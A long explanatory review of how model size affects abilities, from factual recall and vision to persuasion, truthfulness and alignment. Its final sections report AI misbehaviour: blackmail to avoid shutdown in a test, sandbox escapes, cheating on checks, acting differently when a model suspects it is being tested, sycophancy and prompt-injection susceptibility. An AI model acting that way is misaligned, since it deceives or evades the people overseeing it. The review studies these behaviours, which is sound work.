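score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + b)

Here γ is the chance level, σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, each weight w measures how much the benchmark depends on a skill, and b reflects how easy the benchmark is. This structure lets Sloth predict a large model's scores using data from only the smallest model in its family, with errors similar to or lower than those of earlier methods.

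With a fixed budget C, ln N + ln D equals ln(C/6). If β₃ is positive, the skill is highest when

ln N = ½ ln(C/6) + (β₁ − β₂)/(2β₃)

so a skill that responds more strongly to parameters than to tokens gets a larger model. Polo and colleagues allowed only sizes and token counts within the range of their data, from 0.16 to 72 billion parameters and from 0.18 to 15 trillion tokens. Some of the resulting allocations are:

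| Training FLOPs | "Reasoning" | "Knowledge" | "Instruction following" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^21 | 0.93 billion parameters, 0.18 trillion tokens | 0.16 billion, 1.04 trillion | 0.16 billion, 1.04 trillion |
| 3.3 × 10^22 | 31 billion, 0.18 trillion | 0.37 billion, 15 trillion | 0.72 billion, 7.8 trillion |
| 1.1 × 10^24 | 72 billion, 2.6 trillion | 12.4 billion, 15 trillion | 12.4 billion, 15 trillion |

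Sloth links reasoning to model size and knowledge to the amount of training data. It also finds that the reasoning skill best predicts scores on HumanEval, although Roberts and colleagues found that more data was better on that programming test.

Much of the conflict comes from how the skills are labeled. Polo and colleagues chose the labels after seeing which benchmarks went together. Their "knowledge" skill is based on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test school science and common sense and require few obscure facts. Their "reasoning" skill includes MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and both benchmarks require a lot of specialized knowledge. A skill that mixes reasoning with specialized knowledge could well depend on the number of parameters for the reason Roberts and colleagues give.

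The allocations are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Every entry for reasoning and knowledge lies on one of the limits, so the method gives a direction but no real optimum. The 0.72-billion-parameter model for instruction following lies inside the limits, but it would train on more than 10,000 tokens per parameter, about 500 times the usual ratio. Where all models in a family saw the same number of tokens, the family's constant α absorbs the direct effect of data, so the estimate of that effect comes only from the other families. Roberts and colleagues' controlled experiment deserves more weight on the choice between parameters and data.

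### Total and active parameters

So far "parameters" has mostly meant those of dense models, which use all of them for every token. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few. Total parameters include every expert, while active parameters are only those that process a given token. Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, so adding experts increases storage without adding much computation. This is close to an ideal test of whether factual recall and reasoning depend on different resources.

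Jelassi and colleagues began with two artificial tasks. In one, models memorized phone books of random names and numbers. The size of the largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total parameter count, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, models had to find the shortest path through a new network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little on this task, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

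Adding experts helps with phone books because the router can give each of K experts about 1/K of the entries, and only the expert with the right entry has to run. Finding a path, however, requires combining information about many connections at once. The team proved that if a single-layer network is too narrow, it cannot solve some path problems with any number of experts, though a somewhat wider dense network can.

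The team found a similar split in language models it trained on about 65 billion tokens. Trivia scores followed total parameters, but in mathematics and common sense, mixtures did worse than dense models with the same total. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies gave a consistent result for storage. A mixture with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored just 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense model. The mixture stored about 17 bits for each active parameter. Li's test found the same pattern in much larger models. Among 41 mixtures, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, and active parameters explained 41%.

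Adding experts can make reasoning worse. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, pretraining loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA kept rising, but scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose and then fell. GSM8K scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters in this experiment. Models trained mainly on code showed a similar reversal on two programming tests once they had many active parameters.

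The likely reason is that with more experts, each one gets fewer training tokens. That can be enough for storing facts, but learning a procedure may take more. The result supports Roberts and colleagues' finding, using accuracy on real mathematics problems where they had measured only loss on code. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and majority voting over 128 answers both raised scores overall, but neither removed the decline. Nakamura and colleagues note that more training text could move the turning point toward more experts, so the decline may come from a shortage of data rather than a fixed limit.

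These experiments also weaken a claim from the first section, that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities as long as the data stay the same. At equal loss, Jelassi and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models knew more facts than their dense models, and Nakamura and colleagues' models solved more mathematics problems when more experts were active for each token. A model can lower its loss by memorizing or by learning procedures, and the loss alone doesn't show which it did.

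### Small models with search

If small models mainly lack stored facts, a search tool should close much of the gap with larger models. Jin and colleagues recommend adding one, and their result with a 6.7-billion-parameter model is encouraging. But their test prompts already contained a passage with the answer. A real system has to find that passage first, and the model has to ignore irrelevant ones.

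Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, tested the harder case. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters, then gave each one the five best-matching passages from a store of web text. The resulting fall in the loss on the correct answer roughly followed

gain = c × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

where R is the number of tokens in the store and c, δ, ζ and η are fitted constants. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, δ was about 0.60. With the same store and the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model one-tenth the size would therefore gain about four times as much.

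On multiple-choice accuracy, the result reversed, and larger models with more training gained more. Accuracy depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, as the third section explained, so a passage can raise the probability a small model gives the correct answer without raising it above the alternatives. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that retrieval does not simply substitute for scale, because larger models may need the passage less but use it better. The review adds that any claimed saving must account for the resources needed to build, store and search the collection.

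A small store, with one token per parameter, typically gave 91% of the biggest gain, though even the largest stores had only about 20 tokens per parameter. For the larger models, text from their own training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of unseen text. Much of the store's value therefore comes from supplying information that was in the model's training data but that the model had not reliably retained.

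Better search queries improved results on knowledge tests but changed little on the others. A small model with a good search tool can therefore come close to a larger one on questions that a single passage answers, but it will probably stay behind when it has to weigh several passages or reason from them. Tests without search can understate what small models can do in practice, mostly on factual questions.

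## Which other abilities gain little from size?

Extra parameters help most with obscure facts. In visual perception, biology and political persuasion, they often help less than changes in training or in the information a model receives. Performance may improve little with size because the training data lacks the necessary information, training rewards something else, the task has a ceiling, or the test is too noisy to show progress. A developer can fix the first two problems without a larger model.

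### Visual perception

*On the Limits of Scale* compared 19 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from four open-weight (downloadable) families. The models had between 1 and 241 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. The study compared every pair of models within a family on 222 subtasks, which were the question categories with at least 20 questions in eight standard benchmarks. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the 10,434 comparisons. In 375 (3.6%), the smaller model got at least five more questions right. In the rest, the two models tied or the smaller one led by fewer than five questions.

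The exceptions were most common in perception. They made up 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, against 1.5% on a test of understanding diagrams. In one BLINK subtask, the model must choose which of two pieces completes a picture, so guessing gives 50%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model got 84% right, and the 30-billion-parameter one got 60%. Another subtask, which requires combining several views of a scene, produced exceptions in all four model families. Organic chemistry and thermodynamics produced them in three families.

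Some of the 375 exceptions are surely luck, since a lead of five questions can be small. Only 133 had a p-value below 0.05, even before correcting for the more than 10,000 comparisons they were picked from. Recurrence across families is better evidence: 13 subtasks showed exceptions in three or more families, and at most about five would have if the exceptions had been spread at random. Part of that difference may be because subtasks with many questions reach a five-question lead more easily.

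The team then tested some possible causes. Mixture-of-experts models often lost to smaller ones, but excluding them only lowers the rate of exceptions from 3.6% to 3.5%, because it removes about half the comparisons as well as about half the exceptions. Wrong answer keys explain a minority of cases. Three team members checked 127 of the questions that a larger model had missed and, by majority vote, judged 84% to be real errors by the model.

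The gap in size matters more. Exceptions made up 5.9% of comparisons between neighboring sizes, but only 1.4% (9 of 666) of those between the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes. Most exceptions are therefore local dips that a large enough increase in size usually overcomes. Models released under one name can differ in their training data, post-training and the component that processes images, so the study doesn't show that parameter count causes the dips.

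Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed many of the exceptions. When the team retested both models in all 375 cases, the smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. It still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, but the lead reversed in 101. The smaller model's accuracy fell in 251 cases, so the larger model's improvement explains only part of the change. The lead may also have narrowed partly because the cases were selected by their first results, as in Hakim's short-answer experiment.

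The remaining exceptions were again mostly about perception. On BLINK, 42% of the exceptions remained, compared with 8% on the test set of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. One would expect this if the larger model had missed details in the picture, because reasoning can't recover them.

Newer models still make this kind of error. Humanity's Sixth Sense, an October 2026 benchmark, has 522 tasks, such as judging whether a car will fit through a gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%. According to the Russian-language article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), missed visual cues caused 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers, faulty logic caused 5%, and longer reasoning did not help. The benchmark doesn't compare models by size, so it doesn't show whether scale would fix this weakness.

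Some visual skills are improving quickly. IT之家's Chinese-language article *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026) reports that the best score on a test of spotting mistakes in photographs of partly built IKEA furniture rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026. Those scores come from successive model releases, which differ in much more than size.

### Reading analog clocks

Clock reading is a useful case because researchers have tested the effects of both model size and targeted training. ClockBench, a benchmark with 180 clock designs, tests models on telling the time and then doing simple calculations with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 High had the top score as of March 2026, at 50.6%, compared with about 90% for people. When models were wrong, their median error was one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

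The gap has since narrowed. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, quotes a leaderboard score of 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol Max in September 2026. The best score a year earlier was 13.3%. So the claim that AI can't tell the time is becoming outdated, but model size doesn't seem to be the main reason for the improvement.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *State Beyond Appearance*, tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on computer-generated clocks and gauges, counting only exact readings.

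| Model | Clocks | Gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Molmo2, 8 billion parameters | 20.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion, after targeted training | 37.4% | 26.2% |

Using a model with nearly 60 times the parameters raised the clock-reading score by 0.3 points, while targeted training of the small model raised it by 32. Molmo2 also outscored the much larger Qwen model, and the developers of the Molmo series had made synthetic clock images specifically to teach this skill. Size made little difference on photographs of real dials either. Three Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters read 13.8%, 9.0% and 12.2% of them correctly.

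Post-training can matter more than size here. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the Instruct version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.4%, while the Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, scored 14.4%. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5 Nano scored 3.9%, GPT-5 Mini 8.9% and GPT-5 High 11.1%. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but the order suggests a small gain from scale.

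The weakness has two main explanations. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* emphasizes missing data. Training sets may contain too few pictures of clocks, and most watches in online photographs show 10:10 because sellers think it looks attractive. Stanford HAI puts more weight on how models combine visual cues. It cites an experiment in which training on 5,000 synthetic clocks helped with familiar designs but not with real photographs or distorted dials.

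Hu and colleagues' experiment supports both explanations. Their training had three stages:

1. Using 400,000 sets of synthetic images, they trained the visual part of the model to represent the same reading similarly under different lighting and camera angles, and different readings differently.
2. They added 200,000 synthetic examples that went through the reading step by step.
3. They used reinforcement learning on 1,273 real images, with a reward that fell gradually as the answer moved away from the correct reading.

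On the hardest clock images, where both lighting and angle varied, the original model scored 2.0%. The second stage alone raised the score to 5.0%, the first two together to 11.0%, and all three to 20.0%. More examples helped, but the largest gains required changing what training rewarded. The third stage had no effect on its own, probably because a model that almost never gets close to the right answer has little to learn from.

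The synthetic test favors the trained model because its images came from the same process as the training images. Training raised the model's score on real dials by less, from 12.0% to 28.5%. Even so, missing data and an unsuitable training objective explain the results better than a ceiling on accuracy does, since people read about 90% of the ClockBench clocks correctly.

### Proteins and genomes

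Language models can also learn from biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write with an alphabet of 20 letters, and a genome is a much longer sequence written with four. A model trained on many such sequences can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the original and changed letters.

Some of the best models for predicting the effects of mutations are small. R&D World, summarizing the AI Index, reports that MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a benchmark for this task. GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times as large.

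Both models also receive a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related sequences, often from different species, with one sequence in each row and corresponding positions in the same column. If nearly every species has the same letter at a position, changes there have probably been harmful, and natural selection has removed them. If the letter varies freely, a change is more likely to be harmless. *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025), a review, confirms that conserved positions help predict the effects of mutations.

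A simple score shows how much a column can reveal:

score = ln(frequency of the new letter / frequency of the original letter)

Suppose that in an alignment of 1,000 sequences, 980 have the original letter at one position and one has the new letter. The score is ln(1/980), or −6.9. At another position the counts are 400 and 300, so the score is −0.3. Counting alone is enough to show that the first mutation looks much more dangerous. Real models also account for factors such as how closely the species are related and how positions affect each other.

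A model given only one sequence has to estimate these frequencies from what it learned in training about which family the protein belongs to and how each position varies within that family. This resembles the factual recall problem in the previous section, and an alignment helps as a search tool does, by supplying information the model would otherwise have to store. The advantage should be smallest for proteins with few known relatives, because their alignments contain few sequences from which to calculate frequencies.

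Larger biological models still tend to perform better. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that their loss typically follows a power law and that the ESM series of protein models improved with size. It also reports that these models still appear undertrained after training well past the point that would be optimal for text. The small models beat larger ones that had different inputs and designs, so those results don't show that size is useless in biology. A fair test of size would give small and large models the same alignments.

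The training objective is another limitation. Predicting the next or missing letter trains a model to estimate how common a sequence is, which is related to whether a mutation is harmful but not the same. Deep mutational scanning tests for harm more directly: researchers make many mutated versions of a protein in the laboratory and measure how well each one works. *Fine-tuning Protein Language Models with Deep Mutational Scanning improves Variant Effect Prediction*, a 2024 paper, describes training on such measurements from 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 proteins. Predictions for other proteins improved as the number of training proteins grew, while the model stayed the same size.

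### Political persuasion

Persuasion improves with scale, but slowly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, then rated it again. A model's effect is the difference between its participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points.

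The models' training compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000. The table compares the effect of scale with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, all models | 1.59 points |
| Ten times the training computation, same post-training | 1.83 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 points |
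| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 points |

The second row is the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale, because the team gave all those models the same training in conversation. Its 95% interval runs from 1.42 to 2.25 points, so the gain is small but clearly real. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That group is weak evidence about scale, since each developer used different methods.

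The last row compares versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the team believed to be the same size. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, producing the difference between the two versions would take about 160 times as much computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although both probably used several times as much computation in training.

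At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one by predicting how much each would change the participant's mind. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small. Someone with only a small model would need to show that a small reward model works as well.

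Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised their persuasive effect by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. Selecting replies for their predicted effect on opinion worked much better, which suggests that the training objective limits persuasion more than a shortage of examples does.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that persuasion may also have a ceiling, because people can only change their minds so much in one conversation. These models had probably not reached it. The team estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

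The sample is large enough that random error probably doesn't explain the weak trend. It is less clear how well the results apply to ordinary life, where few people would choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's influence remained.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions tested. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its claims were accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points.

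## Do truthfulness, robustness and alignment improve with size?

Truthfulness can fall as other abilities improve, as it did in GPT-4o. Robustness (the ability to withstand misleading or hostile inputs) and alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend) can also lag behind general ability. Several early studies found that larger models did worse on such properties. Current models do much better on some of them, probably more because of post-training than size.

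### Why good behavior might not follow ability

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true or fair, so a better predictor may repeat a common myth more often. But a larger model also learns more of the facts that contradict the myth, so increasing size can make its answer more or less truthful.

Post-training then changes which answers the model tends to give, and it can remove a behavior from both large and small models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a test in which models could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic then revised its safety training, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, has had a blackmail rate of zero on the test.

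The pretraining text matters too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that all had 6.9 billion parameters and differed only in their training text about AI systems, so size can't explain differences among them. It argues that writing about AI can be self-fulfilling, because a model whose training text about AI mostly describes misbehavior is more likely to misbehave when acting as an AI assistant.

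### Which safety tests track general ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale. Each model's capability score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of the twelve scores on which the models differed most. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores.

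Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one reverses the other. They repeated this with training computation in place of capability, using the 21 models for which they could estimate it. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

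| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that graders prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
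| Chatbot Arena | Gives replies that users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
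| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability. They treat correlations below 40% as low, which is close to the threshold for statistical significance. With 26 independent models, a correlation must reach about 39% in either direction to be significant (p < 0.05). The three bias correlations are weaker than that, so they are compatible with no relation. The real threshold is higher because models from the same family resemble each other and so are not independent.

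Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish knowledge from propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, and more capable models are better at that. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave, and there capability doesn't help. The team warns that researchers still have to check each new benchmark, because the distinction could fail elsewhere. (A later section takes up what the correlations imply for research priorities.)

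These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because the models came from many developers and differed in data and post-training. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much scores improve. A benchmark on which the best model beats the worst by two points can have the same correlation as one with a gap of fifty.

### Repeating common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported the best-known early finding, that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The test had 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Lin and colleagues argued that models had learned the false answers by imitating human text, and that training with a different objective would help more than scale.

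By 2024 the trend had reversed, as the strong positive correlation in the table shows. Post-training can't be the whole reason, because Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 69.7% among 27 base models, which have only been pretrained. But post-training seems to help, since scores rose faster with capability in chat models than in base models.

Other explanations are possible. The newer models may be past the point where imitation does the most harm, as on the tasks with U-shaped curves. The questions have also been public since 2021, so some models may have seen the answers in training. Ren and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version, while the 58% is for answers the models wrote themselves, and writing answers could be harder than choosing them.

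Truthfulness doesn't always improve with size either. TruthfulQA scores fell during the pretraining of the Pythia models, and they fell fastest in the larger ones. The original finding that larger models are less truthful still seems to hold for fairly small models trained only to imitate text.

### Agreeing with the user

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views, a behavior known as sycophancy. For example, a model might support a policy when the user sounds progressive and oppose it when the user sounds conservative.

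Ren and colleagues found the same pattern across developers two years later. The correlation of −66.8% is about as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, but in the wrong direction, although they sometimes group sycophancy with the benchmarks that have low correlations. Base models had almost the same correlation, −65.6%, so sycophancy can arise without human raters who reward flattery. A likely cause is that people who express an opinion in writing often get replies from people who share it, and a model that predicts text better learns this pattern.

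Developers have since reduced sycophancy through training. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a substantial improvement with GPT-5, and a month later Anthropic reported a dramatic reduction with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These comparisons are between successive releases, so they do not show whether a larger model would still be more sycophantic than a smaller one after identical post-training.

### Social bias

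The BIG-bench project reported in 2022 that social bias typically grew with scale when the context was ambiguous, and that careful prompting could reduce it. For example, if a passage mentions two people and a stolen phone but doesn't identify the thief, the right answer to "Who stole it?" is that the thief is unknown. A model that has learned more stereotypes has more of them to base a wrong guess on.

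The ambiguous part of BBQ tests this, and its correlation with capability (−37.3%) is consistent with the BIG-bench result but too weak to confirm it. BBQ also has a part in which the passage gives the answer. Scores on that part have a 76.8% correlation with capability because the task is ordinary reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for presenting scores on this easier part as evidence of safety. Overall, the evidence that size either increases or reduces social bias is weak.

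### Does a larger model admit what it doesn't know?

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make something up. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported that larger, more heavily post-trained models often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question. Accuracy can rise at the same time, so a benchmark can't detect this change if it gives refusals and false answers the same score, as Li's test of obscure facts did.

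*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions in many fields, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a false answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one. The overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, so a model that always declines scores zero.

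GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy when the benchmark appeared, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. If no answers were partly correct, its accuracy a satisfies a − 0.55 × (1 − a) = 0.40, so a is about 61%. On the same assumption, the three models' answers break down roughly as follows:

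| Model | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Fable 5 gave fewer than half as many false answers as GPT-5. Much of the difference came from better factual recall, since Fable 5 still guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer, a middling rate among current models. The Decoder also reports that accuracy on this benchmark closely follows size among open-weight models, as expected from the earlier results on factual recall.

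The hallucination rate doesn't seem to follow size in the same way. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, both had fairly low accuracy but also low hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that such models suit systems with a search tool, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. In such a system, a smaller model that readily declines to answer could be a better choice than a larger one that guesses.

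A related property is calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error on MMLU had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The average error was 11.5% higher for chat models than for base models, so post-training seems to have made calibration somewhat worse.

The Brier score, which many researchers use to measure calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. The reason is that it combines two things. If a model always reports confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, then, in its two-outcome form,

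Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, yet it gets a better (lower) Brier score of 0.10. A developer could therefore report an improving Brier score as evidence that larger models are better calibrated when they have only become more accurate.

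### Manipulated inputs

Whether robustness improves with scale depends heavily on the test. Ren and colleagues tested models on fixed sets of text that people had altered or selected to confuse older models, and found that scores had correlations with capability of 45.8% to 81.5%. Some of these sets are altered versions of ordinary language tests, and scores on the unaltered tests had a correlation of 61.7%. Much of the apparent gain in robustness is therefore a gain in understanding language.

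More capable models were no better at refusing when someone tried to talk them into breaking their developers' rules. On three such tests, the correlations between capability and performance ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%, and only the strongest was clearly distinguishable from zero. For image classifiers, general accuracy had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on naturally confusing photographs, but a −41.8% correlation with accuracy on images that researchers had altered specifically to fool a classifier.

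One plausible reason is that a more capable model is better at making sense of a garbled question, but also better at following instructions, including those it should ignore, as on the Inverse Scaling Prize's Prompt Injection task.

Targeted training appears to have changed that trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark, although it is probably one of the largest models anyone has tested. On Anthropic's wider tests of malicious attacks on agents, it did about as well as Opus 4.8. No published study has varied size while holding this kind of safety training fixed, so the effect of size alone is unknown for current models.

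### Misalignment scores at four sizes

The most recent figures on alignment and size come from Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on AI development on pretraining loss. According to IT之家, he said that scores on Anthropic's automated misalignment tests fall as its pretrained models get larger. The table adds results from a separate Anthropic test, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Lower is better in both columns.

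| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score | Sandbox escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 | 3.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (escapes: Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model) | 2.67 | 3.1% |

The misalignment score falls at every step, by 16% in total. But there are only four models, Anthropic doesn't publish their parameter counts, and their post-training may differ. The sandbox results suggest that differences in post-training matter more than size. Mythos 5 escaped in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, so the change between successive releases was many times larger than the gap between Sonnet and Mythos in the latest generation.

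Other comparisons show no benefit from size. Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a benchmark of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task it was meant to verify. Fable 5.2 and the smaller Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and above 10% for models from several other developers. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but rates clearly varied more between developers than between Opus and Fable.

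Kaplan notes that the misalignment scores are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If larger models behave well partly because they recognize the test, a falling score overstates the improvement in alignment.

Anthropic has some direct evidence of this effect. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of testing about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that awareness, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so awareness accounted for only part of the improvement.

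Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model infers the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it infers that the test is about finishing the task. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remain useful for comparing models, even if they don't reliably estimate how often a model will misbehave.

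### Do larger models fail more consistently?

An average score doesn't show whether a model repeats the same mistake or makes a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this difference because the two kinds of failure carry different risks. A capable system that consistently pursues the wrong goal could do harm in a planned way, while one that fails erratically would cause something more like industrial accidents.

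They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. The following example uses squared error on a question with four options.

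| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 70% of the time, each wrong option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

A rise in incoherence means that a larger share of the remaining error is random, not that the model has become less reliable. The third model, for example, is the most accurate and also the most incoherent.

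Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the team describes the second trend as noisy. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. Results on GPQA were similar overall.

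Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. Errors became more random, or incoherent, as reasoning grew longer in Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. When the team split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent but similarly accurate, so the effect wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer. For Qwen3, incoherence at a given reasoning length was almost the same at every model size.

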